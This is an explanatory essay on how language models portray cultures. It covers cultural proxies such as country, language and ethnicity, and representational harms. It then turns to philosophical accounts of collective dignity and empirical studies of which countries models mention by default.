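# Cultural representation in language model outputs, and data curation for collective dignity

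## How does a language model come to portray a culture?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use such models to look things up, draft letters and translate, so the output often describes a people, addresses its members or speaks in their place. Many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, now study which cultures appear in that output and how they are portrayed. In March 2026, a search of the field's main archive for "culture" or "cultural" returned more than 700 papers from the previous two years, according to *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work.

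*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026), a study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, gives the example of an Indian office worker who writes "Kindly do the needful" in an email and asks a writing assistant to make the text more professional. Mistral-7B, a small open model, changed the sentence to "Please complete the task". The new sentence keeps the request but loses two meanings the original has in Indian English, where "kindly" marks respect for someone of higher rank and "do the needful" conveys an obligation within a hierarchy.

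The new sentence contains nothing false and mentions no culture. Any fault lies in its manner of speaking. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as one of four dimensions along which language technology can favour one culture over another. Manner differs between cultures more than people tend to expect. For example, a Polish speaker can politely offer help in the imperative, which would sound rude in English.

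Another dimension is knowledge, both of facts, such as which foods a kosher diet forbids, and of concepts. About a quarter of the concepts in one sample from non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a standard inventory of English word meanings. A model can also get its facts right and still err in which culture it mentions or what it treats as worth mentioning. For example, beer reviews are often used in work on programs that detect opinions, but they mean little where nobody drinks beer. Values are another dimension. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an eleven-year-old Romanian boy asks for male role models and is given the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, on the ground that he played a significant role in the country's history. The historical claim is correct, but the model is wrong to present him as someone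 to admire.

Real cases often involve more than one of the four. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that levels of formality in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society, so a mistake of manner in Japanese is partly a mistake about values. "Kindly" seems to be a similar case.

### From training text to answer

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, developers feed it very large amounts of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given a request to polish an email, it might continue with a second request.

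Post-training turns this into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to imitate them. In preference training, which comes next, the model generates several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Developers then adjust the language model so that answers with a high predicted score become more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to the version they started from. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the parameters directly from the rankings. Another language model can also replace the human judges. That is cheaper at scale, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that the model being trained may inherit the judge's biases. Companies repeat the whole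 cycle many times.

Prompting can change a model's output without changing its parameters, because it changes the text that the model continues. When Navneet and colleagues asked for clearer grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions", the models removed 29 per cent fewer of the regional markers than when asked for professional prose.

Mihalcea and colleagues distinguish two sources of skew. "Knowledge bias" enters in pretraining, where a model acquires most of what it can state about a people. "Alignment bias" enters in post-training, which shifts the model towards certain ways of using that knowledge. The missing "kindly" could have either origin. Perhaps the pretraining text included few Indian office emails, or perhaps the fine-tuning examples came from American offices and the people who ranked answers preferred "please". The word "professional" in the prompt may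 also have contributed. One rewritten sentence isn't enough to identify the cause, so projects such as *The Culture Funnel* (2026) look for cultural content in the training data at each stage.

### What stands in for culture

*Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, defines culture as the ideas, customs and social behaviour of a particular way of life. It follows the critic Raymond Williams in using the word in the plural, because social and economic groups within a nation have their own cultures. The definition is sensible, but researchers can't use it in an experiment as it stands. It is also one of many, since two anthropologists had already collected 164 definitions by 1952.

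To test how a model portrays a culture, researchers use a cultural proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a country, a language or an ethnic group. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies like these than on established theories from social science. An earlier survey, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), found no study in its sample that acknowledged the difficulty of defining culture or engaged with what social scientists have written about it.

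Country is the proxy for culture with the best evidence against it. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that had used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire framework for cultural values. About 80 per cent of the variation in values lay within countries and 20 per cent between them. Measured in standard deviations, people within a country typically differ from one another about twice as much as national averages do (√(0.8/0.2) = 2). Some borders also never followed a culture. The British, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

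The 80 per cent figure covers only values, as measured by one family of questionnaires. National differences in food, ritual or forms of address could be larger or smaller. Taras and colleagues also grant that a country can be a fair proxy for culture when its residents resemble one another and differ from their neighbours, and schools, media and political institutions push countries in that direction. Still, many benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models, don't check whether a country meets these conditions. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks and found one that places Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

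Language fails in a different way, because one language can span many cultures. A medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, and *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that these people differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources. Conversely, the Nordic countries share a fairly homogeneous culture but speak several languages. Language remains the usual proxy largely because every prompt is in one, whereas users seldom state their region or religion. It is nearly useless for the Indian email, which is in English and would be grouped with messages from Ohio.

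Ethnic group seems closer to what people mean by culture, but ethnic and racial categories used in one country often don't fit another. The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie has written that in Nigeria she was "Igbo and Roman Catholic" and had no need to think of herself as Black until after she crossed the Atlantic. One person can also draw on several cultures at once. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025) documents a 2025 seminar where participants discussed a Korean annotator, someone whose answers serve as reference data about Korea. The annotator may draw on Korean heritage, years in the United States or working life in a global profession like computer science, but the dataset records "Korean" in each case.

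All of these proxies also describe a culture at only one point in time. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. In the first surveys of each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. A test built on the early answers would now mark a correct description of either country as wrong.

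Benchmarks can easily lose disagreement within a group because they need an answer key. In several of the benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues examined, the majority vote of a few annotators counts as the truth and dissent counts as noise. Anthropologists consider that dissent part of the culture. Survey evidence is consistent with this view. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people in different countries for everyday examples of values and found that in most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them.

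Researchers know much of this. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations sections of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. About 28 per cent of the papers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group, and 12 per cent acknowledged that their data did not reflect cultural change. Taras and colleagues describe the same habit in management research, where authors kept using national scores and added a paragraph explaining why this was a problem.

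Proxies can still be useful. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls them "partial windows", which seems about right, and the 2024 survey recommends only that researchers state which proxy they used. A result about "Indian culture" that rests on country labels is about an average over India, and it can still be a good result. But the choice of what to measure is also biased. Most of the benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues reviewed treat culture as a store of facts or as a set of attitudes that a survey can capture. Far fewer cover how people act and speak in a given situation, which is where the Indian email went wrong.

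### Datasets as maps

*Confusing the Map for the Territory*, published in Communications of the ACM, compares a dataset about culture to a map. A map is useful because it leaves most of the world out, provided the reader knows how it misrepresents the rest. The Mercator projection, long the standard for navigation, distorts the relative sizes of the continents. Colonial powers still used such maps to draw borders through communities they knew little about.

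Datasets simplify in similar ways. Whether a word is an insult depends on who says it, to whom and why, but a list of offensive terms records only the word. Classifiers trained on such lists have flagged "queer" as hate speech when used by people who had reclaimed it. Datasets also reflect the point of view of the people who made their contents. Suppose a developer adds thousands of photographs of non-Western places, mostly from tourists and museum collections. The dataset is now larger and more varied by country, but it still shows those places as outsiders see them.

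Many projects gather cultural knowledge by searching the web for statements of the form "in this group, people believe that". Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink is evidence that a speaker is from the American Midwest, whereas the remark that Midwesterners say "pop" is common lore about them. A program that collects such remarks learns the lore, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can learn only stereotypes. This seems right for text about groups, but it is less convincing for text that members of a group write for their own purposes. An archive of Indian office emails, for example, would contain "do the needful" many times without any claims about Indians.

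A navigator can correct for the distortion in a Mercator map because it follows a known formula, but no formula relates a set of web pages to the people they describe. The nearest substitute is a record of who collected the data, from whom, when and for what use. At the 2025 seminar, some participants argued for more data, and others for more context and expertise in how developers handle it. Participants also discussed which aspects of culture anyone should encode at all. That question is serious, but declining to build a dataset doesn't make a model neutral, because the model still has whatever picture of the culture its pretraining text happened to contain.

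The column also suggests including several descriptions of the same thing. An Akan drum from Ghana can be an object of trauma in the history of the slave trade and an ordinary part of social life today. A record that included both descriptions would represent the culture better, though still only partially.

### When a portrayal does harm

An incomplete or mistaken portrayal need not injure anyone. Researchers use the term representational harm for cases where a system shows some social groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Corvi, Washington and colleagues, in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), start from this definition. The contrast is with harms of allocation, where a system denies someone a resource, such as a loan or a job. The literature generally distinguishes three kinds:

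- Stereotyping applies a fixed, over-general belief to the members of a group. The belief can be flattering, as when a model describes Asian immigrants as naturally hard-working.
- Demeaning attaches degrading associations to a group or threatens its members' sense of security or dignity. A condescending reply to someone who writes in a non-standard dialect is an example from *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).
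- Erasure leaves out or plays down a group, or something that belongs to it. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study in which people in the Global South probed image generators for failures, the generators collapsed region-specific concepts into the nearest Western equivalent.

A single output can fall under more than one heading. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, reported that a prompt for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies. *Going PLACES* classifies this as stereotyping, since the output presents one region's customs as typical of Indian weddings. For someone from Karnataka, it could equally count as erasure, because their own region's ceremonies are missing.

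Whether the rewritten email counts as erasure depends on the definition. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) quotes a broad definition from an earlier survey, which covers any omission of a group's language or experiences and so includes the loss of "kindly". Liu and colleagues think such definitions are too loose to use for measurement, and ask for an explicit account of what the output should have reflected.

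Corvi and colleagues also distinguish what a system does from what follows from it. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the salt arriving is its effect. Similarly, they treat a stereotyping sentence as an act and the harm, reinforcing a damaging social hierarchy, as its effect. They hold that this effect occurs as soon as the system produces the sentence, which is a strong claim because perhaps nobody has read it yet. Whether a reader then believes the stereotype or feels hurt by it is a separate question, and counting stereotyping outputs does not measure either.

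## What is collective dignity, and can a text injure it?

The harm in a demeaning description of a people is harder to name than the harm a wrong tax rate does to someone who relies on it, because the description may cost nobody money and convince no reader. Many philosophers and lawyers say it injures the dignity of the people described. But "dignity" has several senses, and in at least one of them, no text can injure it.

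### Worth and standing

Dignity originally depended on rank. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) describes an aristocratic sense of the word, in which a person showed dignity by behaving as a superior position required. People still use the word similarly for good manners or unusual virtue. Some people have more of this kind of dignity than others, and anyone can lose it.

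Immanuel Kant gave the word a sense that applies to everyone. He held that everything else has a price, but human beings have dignity because they are rational and can live by moral rules they give themselves. Others must therefore treat them as ends and never merely as means. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor stresses that this worth rests on a capacity all humans share, regardless of what anyone has made of it, which is why we extend the same respect to people in a coma. It also means that nobody can lose dignity in Kant's sense, so, as Rueda and colleagues point out, an AI system can't degrade it. People who say dignity was violated most likely mean that somebody treated a person as if they had no such worth.

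That reading shifts attention from what people are worth to how they treat one another. Suppose a stranger is standing on a woman's foot. She doesn't need to explain that the world is better when people keep off each other's feet, or appeal to his sympathy. She can simply tell him to move, and he owes her compliance and an apology. The example comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom dignity includes this authority to make demands of other people. He calls it "second-personal" because it exists only between someone who says "you" and someone who can answer. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) builds on this account and adds two points. A person can respect someone and still refuse a demand they find unjustified, but they have to take it seriously and will normally owe a reason. People also signal that they accept each other's standing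 through ordinary politeness. Relational dignity, in this sense, is the standing people give or deny one another in how they address and treat each other.

Politeness complicates this because a word that marks rank can also show respect. Taylor notes that some democratic societies thought it essential to call everyone "Mr" or "Mrs", where earlier societies had called some people "Lord" and others by their first names. The "kindly" that a writing assistant removed from an Indian office email showed respect to the recipient, but it also acknowledged that sender and recipient were unequal. Someone who cares about relational dignity could regret that the edit removed a sign of respect and still be glad that it removed a sign of hierarchy.

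Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher working in South Africa, develops another relational account of dignity from ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other persons. For Metz, human beings have dignity because of their capacity for community, which means identifying with others as part of a "we" and caring about how their lives go. Kant bases dignity on the ability to govern oneself, so the two would probably judge some texts differently. A text that teaches neighbouring peoples to distrust each other is clearly wrong on Metz's view, even if it leaves everyone free to make their own choices. Metz still attributes dignity to each person rather than to the community.

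### What members of a group share

Collective dignity can mean either the standing of a group and its way of life as worthy of respect, or the equal standing of its members as members of the group. Most of the philosophical work concerns the second meaning.

Taylor starts from the idea that people come to understand who they are in dialogue with others, partly by accepting and partly by fighting the picture others have of them. If the society around them portrays their group as contemptible, they may come to believe it. Many writers hold that Europeans have projected an image of colonised peoples as uncivilised since 1492, and have often managed to impose it. The anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon thought this imposed image was the colonisers' major weapon. On this view, people need recognition, and being refused it can leave them with a crippling self-hatred.

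This is partly a claim about psychology, and philosophers have tended to take it for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an assumption of most theories of recognition, and Taylor allows that people may debate whether its importance has been exaggerated. It also leaves out an important case, that of a self-assured person who may read a contemptuous account of their people and merely think less of the writer. If the injury were damaged self-esteem, this reader would not have been injured.

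The philosopher Avishai Margalit defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives someone good reason to regard their self-respect as injured. The person's actual feelings don't decide the matter, so the definition covers the self-assured reader. Neuhäuser (2011), in *Humiliation: The Collective Dimension*, adopts this definition and gives two examples. A contented slave is humiliated without feeling it, whereas someone who feels humiliated by the loss of an expensive handbag is mistaken.

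Margalit also distinguishes humiliation from insult, which lowers a person's social position but leaves their self-respect as a human being intact. Neuhäuser finds this distinction too sharp and adds a middle category, "social dignity", which is the standing of a fully respected member of a particular society. Going without shoes, for example, is debasing only in some societies. The category is useful here because few descriptions of a culture deny its members' humanity, but many suggest that they are not quite full members of modern society.

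In Neuhäuser's account, an act against some people can humiliate others who weren't there if it targets something they all share, if that shared thing matters to their self-respect, and if society approves of the act or does nothing about it. He applies this to the Los Angeles riots of 1992, which began when a court acquitted four white policemen who had beaten Rodney King, a Black man, and not when the beating became public. The beating humiliated King, and on this reading the acquittal also humiliated everyone who could see that the same thing might happen to them with the same result.

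A group can also suffer humiliation more directly, as when an airport sends everyone who looks Muslim through a separate, harsher security check. The group needn't have mattered to its members beforehand. Neuhäuser argues that if the airport singled out green-eyed people taller than 180 centimetres, being tall and green-eyed would soon become part of how those travellers saw themselves.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron deals specifically with text in *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), where he compares publications that attack a group to libel. One of his examples is Joseph Beauharnais, who handed out leaflets in Chicago that attributed rape, robbery and drugs to Black people in general. An Illinois court fined him $200 under a law against such publications, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four in 1952. A group libel can make a factual claim, as the leaflet did.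 It can also be a degrading image, like the posters an agitator put up in the English town of Leamington Spa showing Britons of African ancestry as apes, or a notice such as "Christians only". Each attacks what Waldron calls basic social standing, meaning a person's recognition as an equal and as someone with rights.

In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, Waldron distinguishes hurt feelings from injured dignity. He thinks the law should not reach a newspaper cartoon that depicts a religious leader as a terrorist, because it causes only offence. He is most concerned about posters and published pages, because they last longer than an insult shouted in the street and become part of the surroundings in which people have to live and bring up children.

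### A modest argument about language models

These accounts support an argument with three premises:

1. A person's standing among others depends partly on how people publicly portray the groups that person belongs to.
2. Demeaning portrayals lower that standing, and so do some omissions.
3. Language models now portray groups to very many people.

If all three are true, the text that models produce can lower people's standing as members of a group. This conclusion is about standing, not inherent worth in Kant's sense, and it doesn't require a group to be anything more than its members.

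The first premise seems safe, since someone who meets a member of an unfamiliar people often has little other information about them. The second may be a prediction that people who read demeaning portrayals will treat members of the group worse, which needs evidence about readers. Or it may mean that such a portrayal is itself a public denial that these people are equals. Waldron relies mainly on the latter reading. He doesn't try to show that hate speech laws reduce discrimination, and argues that the visible denial is itself the thing to prevent.

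However, it seems that only a person can deny a group's dignity, and a language model is arguably not a person. Van der Rijt and colleagues report that philosophers usually think an entity outside the moral community lacks the standing to offend anyone's dignity. Neuhäuser likewise holds that defiling a group's symbol humiliates the group only if somebody intends it to. Many people judged the Danish cartoons of Muhammad by this standard, as mockery not intended to humiliate. If these views are right, a model that produces a crude joke about a sacred figure does not humiliate anyone.

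But Neuhäuser requires intention only for attacks on symbols. An airport official who believes the separate security check is reasonable still humiliates the travellers. Margalit's definition includes conditions as well as behaviour, and a widely used model that describes some peoples in contemptuous terms looks like such a condition. If the people who trained, tested and sold the model learn about these descriptions and leave them in place, they resemble the society that did nothing after the beating of Rodney King. So the model's lack of intentions doesn't defeat the argument, but it moves the responsibility to the developer and makes it depend on what the developer knew or should have known.

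The third premise is numerically true, but it fits Waldron's account imperfectly. A chatbot's reply appears on one person's screen and then usually disappears, which makes it more like a spoken remark than a poster, and members of the group may never see it. But a single model gives similar replies to enormous numbers of people, many of whom paste them into web pages, school essays and reports, where they become part of the surroundings. For text that stays in a private chat, the argument has to rest on the prediction about readers, which makes it less certain.

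### Does the group itself have dignity?

A stronger claim is that a group or its culture has a standing of its own, which someone could violate even if no member lost anything. Some legal language suggests this by giving a right to a people and attributing dignity to its culture. Article 15 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, gives Indigenous peoples a right to the "dignity and diversity of their cultures, traditions, histories and aspirations". Education and public information must reflect these appropriately, and states must act against prejudice in consultation with the peoples concerned.

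Article 4 of UNESCO's 2001 Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity is closer to the modest argument, and its wording implies that cultures matter because people do. It describes the defence of cultural diversity as "inseparable from respect for human dignity", and it forbids anyone to invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights or limit their scope.

Neither declaration is a binding treaty, and neither defines dignity. Both apply mainly to states, and it is unclear whether a company's chatbot counts as "public information" under Article 15. A legal right also doesn't prove much about moral status, since companies and universities have legal rights without being assumed to have inherent worth. A people could hold the right in Article 15 even if only its members have dignity.

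A better argument for the stronger claim comes from what groups ask for. Taylor discusses French-speaking Canadians, who want their language and culture to survive through indefinite future generations. The needs of people alive today can justify much support for French, but they can't justify that goal, because living speakers could flourish even if their great-grandchildren spoke only English. The goal seems to involve more than the interests of present members. Taylor traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who thought that a people, like a person, should be true to itself.

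The obvious objection is that collective dignity reduces to the dignity of individuals. Neuhäuser mostly agrees. In his view, only beings that can feel, choose and govern themselves have dignity, and a collective has none apart from its members. But he denies that we can therefore ignore groups. A single traveller pulled aside at an airport may just have been unlucky, and the humiliation becomes visible only when we look at who else the guards pulled aside. Waldron also describes the concern behind group libel laws as ultimately individualistic. The objection therefore leaves the modest argument intact but weakens the stronger claim, whose defenders would have to explain how a culture can be injured when none of its past, present or future members is.

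The stronger claim also has a bad record in practice. Article 301 of the Turkish penal code made it a crime to insult "Turkishness", and prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk under it after he said that a million Armenians and thirty thousand Kurds had been killed in Turkey. A court later dropped the case. Neuhäuser argues that Turkishness does not exist, so nobody can humiliate it.

Pamuk is himself Turkish, which leads to the other objection, that nobody can speak for a divided group. If a nation has a dignity of its own, somebody has to decide what that dignity requires, and in practice that will often be the government or the most powerful faction. The modest argument can usually avoid this problem. Nobody needed an authorised representative of Black Britons to know that the Leamington Spa posters denied their equality. But some injuries depend on what an object or a story means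 to insiders, and insiders disagree, as the survey evidence on values within countries suggests they would. Picking one faction's answer also does harm, because a model that presents a divided people as unanimous treats its dissenters as if they were not really part of it.

### Four test cases

The modest argument is useful only if it reveals problems that a check for accuracy or inclusion would miss. Four invented cases help test whether it does.

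| Case | Accurate? | Group included? | Dignity injured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering falsehood | No | Yes | Somewhat, through condescension |
| A true account of a harmful custom | Yes | Yes | No, unless the selection is slanted |
| An exact copy of a restricted sacred text | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it ignores a known request |
| Complete omission | Nothing false | No | Only where the group had reason to expect a mention |

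Suppose a model tells a student that a certain Amazonian people has never known violence and lives in perfect harmony with the forest. Waldron's account gives little reason to object, because the claim doesn't attack anyone's equality. Taylor's account gives more reason, because he criticises people who praise cultures they have never studied, and calls such praise an act of "breathtaking condescension". He suggests that we owe a presumption of worth to any culture that has given meaning to many lives over a long time. We should expect to find something to admire in it, but we have to study it to learn whether we do, and what. A model trained to say something nice about every people gives praise without that study. The injury is minor compared with that of a racist leaflet, but it can grow. When members of this people ask for a road or a mobile phone mast, outsiders who believed the flattering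 picture may decide that they are no longer authentic.

A model can accurately answer a user's question about a harmful custom, such as child marriage in some region, without injuring the group's dignity. Neuhäuser holds that a true statement that a group committed serious crimes humiliates nobody, however unwelcome it is. Taylor expects any culture to contain things to abhor as well as things that deserve respect, and Article 4 of the UNESCO declaration bars invoking cultural diversity to override the girls' rights. Withholding the facts to protect the group's reputation would sacrifice the interests of some members to those of others.

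A model can do harm through its choice of which true facts to mention. If a user asks about wedding music in the same region and the model brings up child marriage, every sentence may be true, but the answer associates everyone who lives there with the practice. This partly resembles the Chicago leaflet, which presented crimes as typical of a whole people. A sentence-by-sentence accuracy check would not catch the problem. A fair account of child marriage would include how common it is, who practises it and who in the region opposes it.

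In the sacred text case, a community reserves a ceremonial song for initiated members, and a model prints the song word for word for anyone who asks. The copy is accurate, and the culture is represented. It is hard to find any humiliation, since nobody has denied the members' equality or intended to defile the song. Darwall's account best explains what may be wrong. The community has asked others not to repeat the song, and a developer who knows of the request and ignores it treats the community as people whose requests don't count, much like the man who stays on the woman's foot. A developer who had never heard of the request would have made a mistake, which is less serious. Respect doesn't require the developer to grant the request, since a reasoned refusal can also be respectful, but it does require an answer. Concern for accuracy or inclusion gives no reason to offer one.

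The accounts disagree most about the last case, complete omission. Waldron's argument applies only to what is published, so it doesn't cover omissions. But Taylor reports that campaigners for wider school and university curricula object to omission because it gives excluded students a demeaning picture of themselves, as though all creativity belonged to European men. Not every omission can be an injury, though. A recipe, for example, has no reason to mention a group's poetry. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims erasure has to say what the output should have contained. For dignity, the relevant test seems to be whether the text claims to cover a field in which the group has a place, as a list of the world's great literatures does.

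Even then, adding the missing group may not help much. Taylor discusses a remark attributed to the novelist Saul Bellow: "When the Zulus produce a Tolstoy we will read him." One of its faults is assuming that excellence must take a form we already know. A model asked for the world's greatest novels will leave out any tradition whose finest work is oral praise poetry. Adding one Zulu novelist to the list would satisfy a test for inclusion but leave that assumption in place.

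### Is the word worth keeping?

Condescension, slanted selection, an ignored request and an unjustified omission are different complaints, and each already has a name, so a sceptic could fairly ask what "dignity" adds. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin asked this about medicine in 2003 and concluded that dignity is a useless concept. *Dignity as recognition respect* quotes her as saying that it "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy".

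Barclay (2017), in *Dignitarian medical ethics*, replies with evidence from patients. According to a summary on the bioethics news site BioEdge, *'Human dignity' is not 'useless'*, she agrees with Macklin that inherent dignity is useless. The dignity she defends is equal status, which people confer on one another by following social norms for treating others as equals. A hospital could respect a patient's autonomy by obtaining her consent to every procedure, yet deny her equal status by leaving her half-dressed in a corridor while the staff talked about her as though she weren't there.

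This is a good answer to Macklin, and it also applies to text, since a description can demean people without interfering with anyone's choices. But Barclay's account still needs a way to tell what counts as equal treatment. Not every difference in status is an indignity, and the norms differ between societies. Using someone's first name, for example, conveys friendly equality in one office and contempt in another.

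The same dispute returned in AI ethics in 2025. Rueda and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it, and that writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly. They think the word often serves as a slogan or ends discussion, and that it frequently stands in for something more concrete, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, which they would rather people named directly. Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, objects that people should clarify a complex word rather than banish it, and that dignity serves a political purpose in human rights law, where it helps to protect people from atrocities. That is true, but Rueda and colleagues mainly attack unspecific uses of the word, so part of Green's reply doesn't address their argument.

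Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, answer more directly. They accept that people use the word "dignity" sloppily, and ask those who use it to state which type they mean and whose point of view they are taking. A designer may intend to show respect that the user doesn't feel. For example, customers in one country may find a product's features respectful, but when the firm copies those features into a product for another country, people there may conclude that it didn't bother to think about them.

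They also reject replacing dignity with its components, comparing it to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation all contribute to that status, but none can stand in for it, and the mix differs between countries. Similarly, a system could give people plenty of autonomy but little equality. The comparison shows that dignity could be a useful composite, but not that it already is one, because researchers broadly agree on what goes into socioeconomic status and don't agree on what goes into dignity. A further argument, that AI is complex and so needs an equally complex ethical concept, is weaker because a complex concept can still give poor guidance about a complex system.

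On balance, Lamberton and colleagues have the better case when "dignity" is used narrowly to mean standing. "Condescending" and "slanted" describe what is wrong with two particular texts, but we need some idea of equal standing to explain why the people described have a complaint that making the text accurate and inclusive might not resolve. When "dignity" is used more broadly, Rueda and colleagues are right to want a more specific word.

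Dignity is difficult to measure even in the narrow sense. Lamberton and colleagues recommend surveys that ask people whether they feel respected, and point to versions developed in the global South as well as the West. These would be informative about users, but Margalit's contented slave would report feeling respected, and the people a model describes are often not its users, so they would not be surveyed.

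## Which cultures appear in model outputs, and how are they depicted?

If the way models portray a people can lower its members' standing, it matters which peoples they portray and how. The simplest place to start is with questions that leave the model to supply a people or country, such as "What traditional dances exist?"

### When nobody names a place

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, put 1,320 questions of this sort to eight models in each of 24 languages. Their dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), covers 66 subjects, from the role of neighbours to film industries. A typical question is what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The researchers used another model to list up to five countries that each answer referred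 to. They checked 264 of these lists by hand and found 98 per cent of them correct.

Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43 per cent for Cohere's Command R to 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan appeared most often in answers from five models and the United States in answers from two. The two countries tied at 1,493 mentions each in answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

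"Obsessed" is a strong word for this, since only about 5 per cent of all answers mentioned Japan when prompts in Japanese are set aside. The share was much higher in English, where 2,893 answers (27 per cent) mentioned Japan and 2,028 mentioned the United States. English, Chinese and Russian prompts together produced almost half of the references to Japan. Of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, eleven produced more mentions of Japan than of the United States, and eleven produced fewer.

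In languages with little text on the web, models' answers focused more on countries where the language is spoken. In Assamese, 83 per cent of answers were about India, where the language is official. In Amharic, the average model named 38 countries, compared with 157 in English. An Ethiopian who asks in Amharic may be glad to read about Ethiopia, but will read about far fewer other countries than someone who asks in English.

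The researchers also compared open models before and after post-training, using only English questions. Averaged over eight models, references to Japan rose from 148 to 341 and references to the United States from 299 to 343, while those to India fell from 146 to 92. The published intermediate versions of the OLMo models show when the change first appears. OLMo 3 7B named Japan 35 times after pretraining and 395 times after supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 2 7B, the same stage mainly increased references to the United States, from 97 to 520. So fine-tuning seems to concentrate answers on one or two countries, though not always the same ones.

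That comparison has a weakness. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to choose a place, so the researchers first showed them worked examples and discarded answers that repeated the example countries. The base version of OLMo 3 gave no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions. Japan and the United States still came up often when three of the finished OLMo models received the same examples, so the change of prompt probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

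CROQ measures which example a model gives when it has to give one. People rarely ask for that, so the results don't show how often Japan turns up in ordinary conversations. There is also no human comparison, and many people asked for a custom from anywhere in the world might choose a Japanese one too. Perhaps questions about traditions or manners suggest somewhere distinctive, and writers in many languages use Japan as the standard example of such a place. The results by topic fit this guess, since the United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan dropped to third or fourth place on politics and history. If the guess is right, models may mention Japan often but still describe it as outsiders see it.

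### Is the default Western?

Researchers have usually reported that model outputs favour Western cultures. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that when people asked GPT models in languages other than English about things like holidays and songs, the models often gave answers from English-speaking culture. GPT-4 did this most. In the CROQ results, by contrast, models mostly kept to countries where the language of the prompt is official. This difference could be because the CROQ models are mostly newer, or because the CROQ prompt draws attention to place.

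Answers that name no country could also lean toward one culture. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) looked for this by having Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences about death, time, success, family and freedom, such as "Death is like ...". They ran each sentence 20 times with no culture specified and 20 times each for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. They then converted every metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tested whether the metaphors produced with no culture specified were closer to the American ones than to those for each of the other countries.

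In six of the 20 comparisons, the model's default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones. In two they were closer to another country's (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom), and in twelve there was no clear difference. Metaphors for death leaned American most strongly, and those for family didn't lean at all. The results come from one model and a small sample, and distance between embeddings is an indirect measure of a worldview. They still suggest that the model's defaults are American on some subjects and not tied to any particular country on others.

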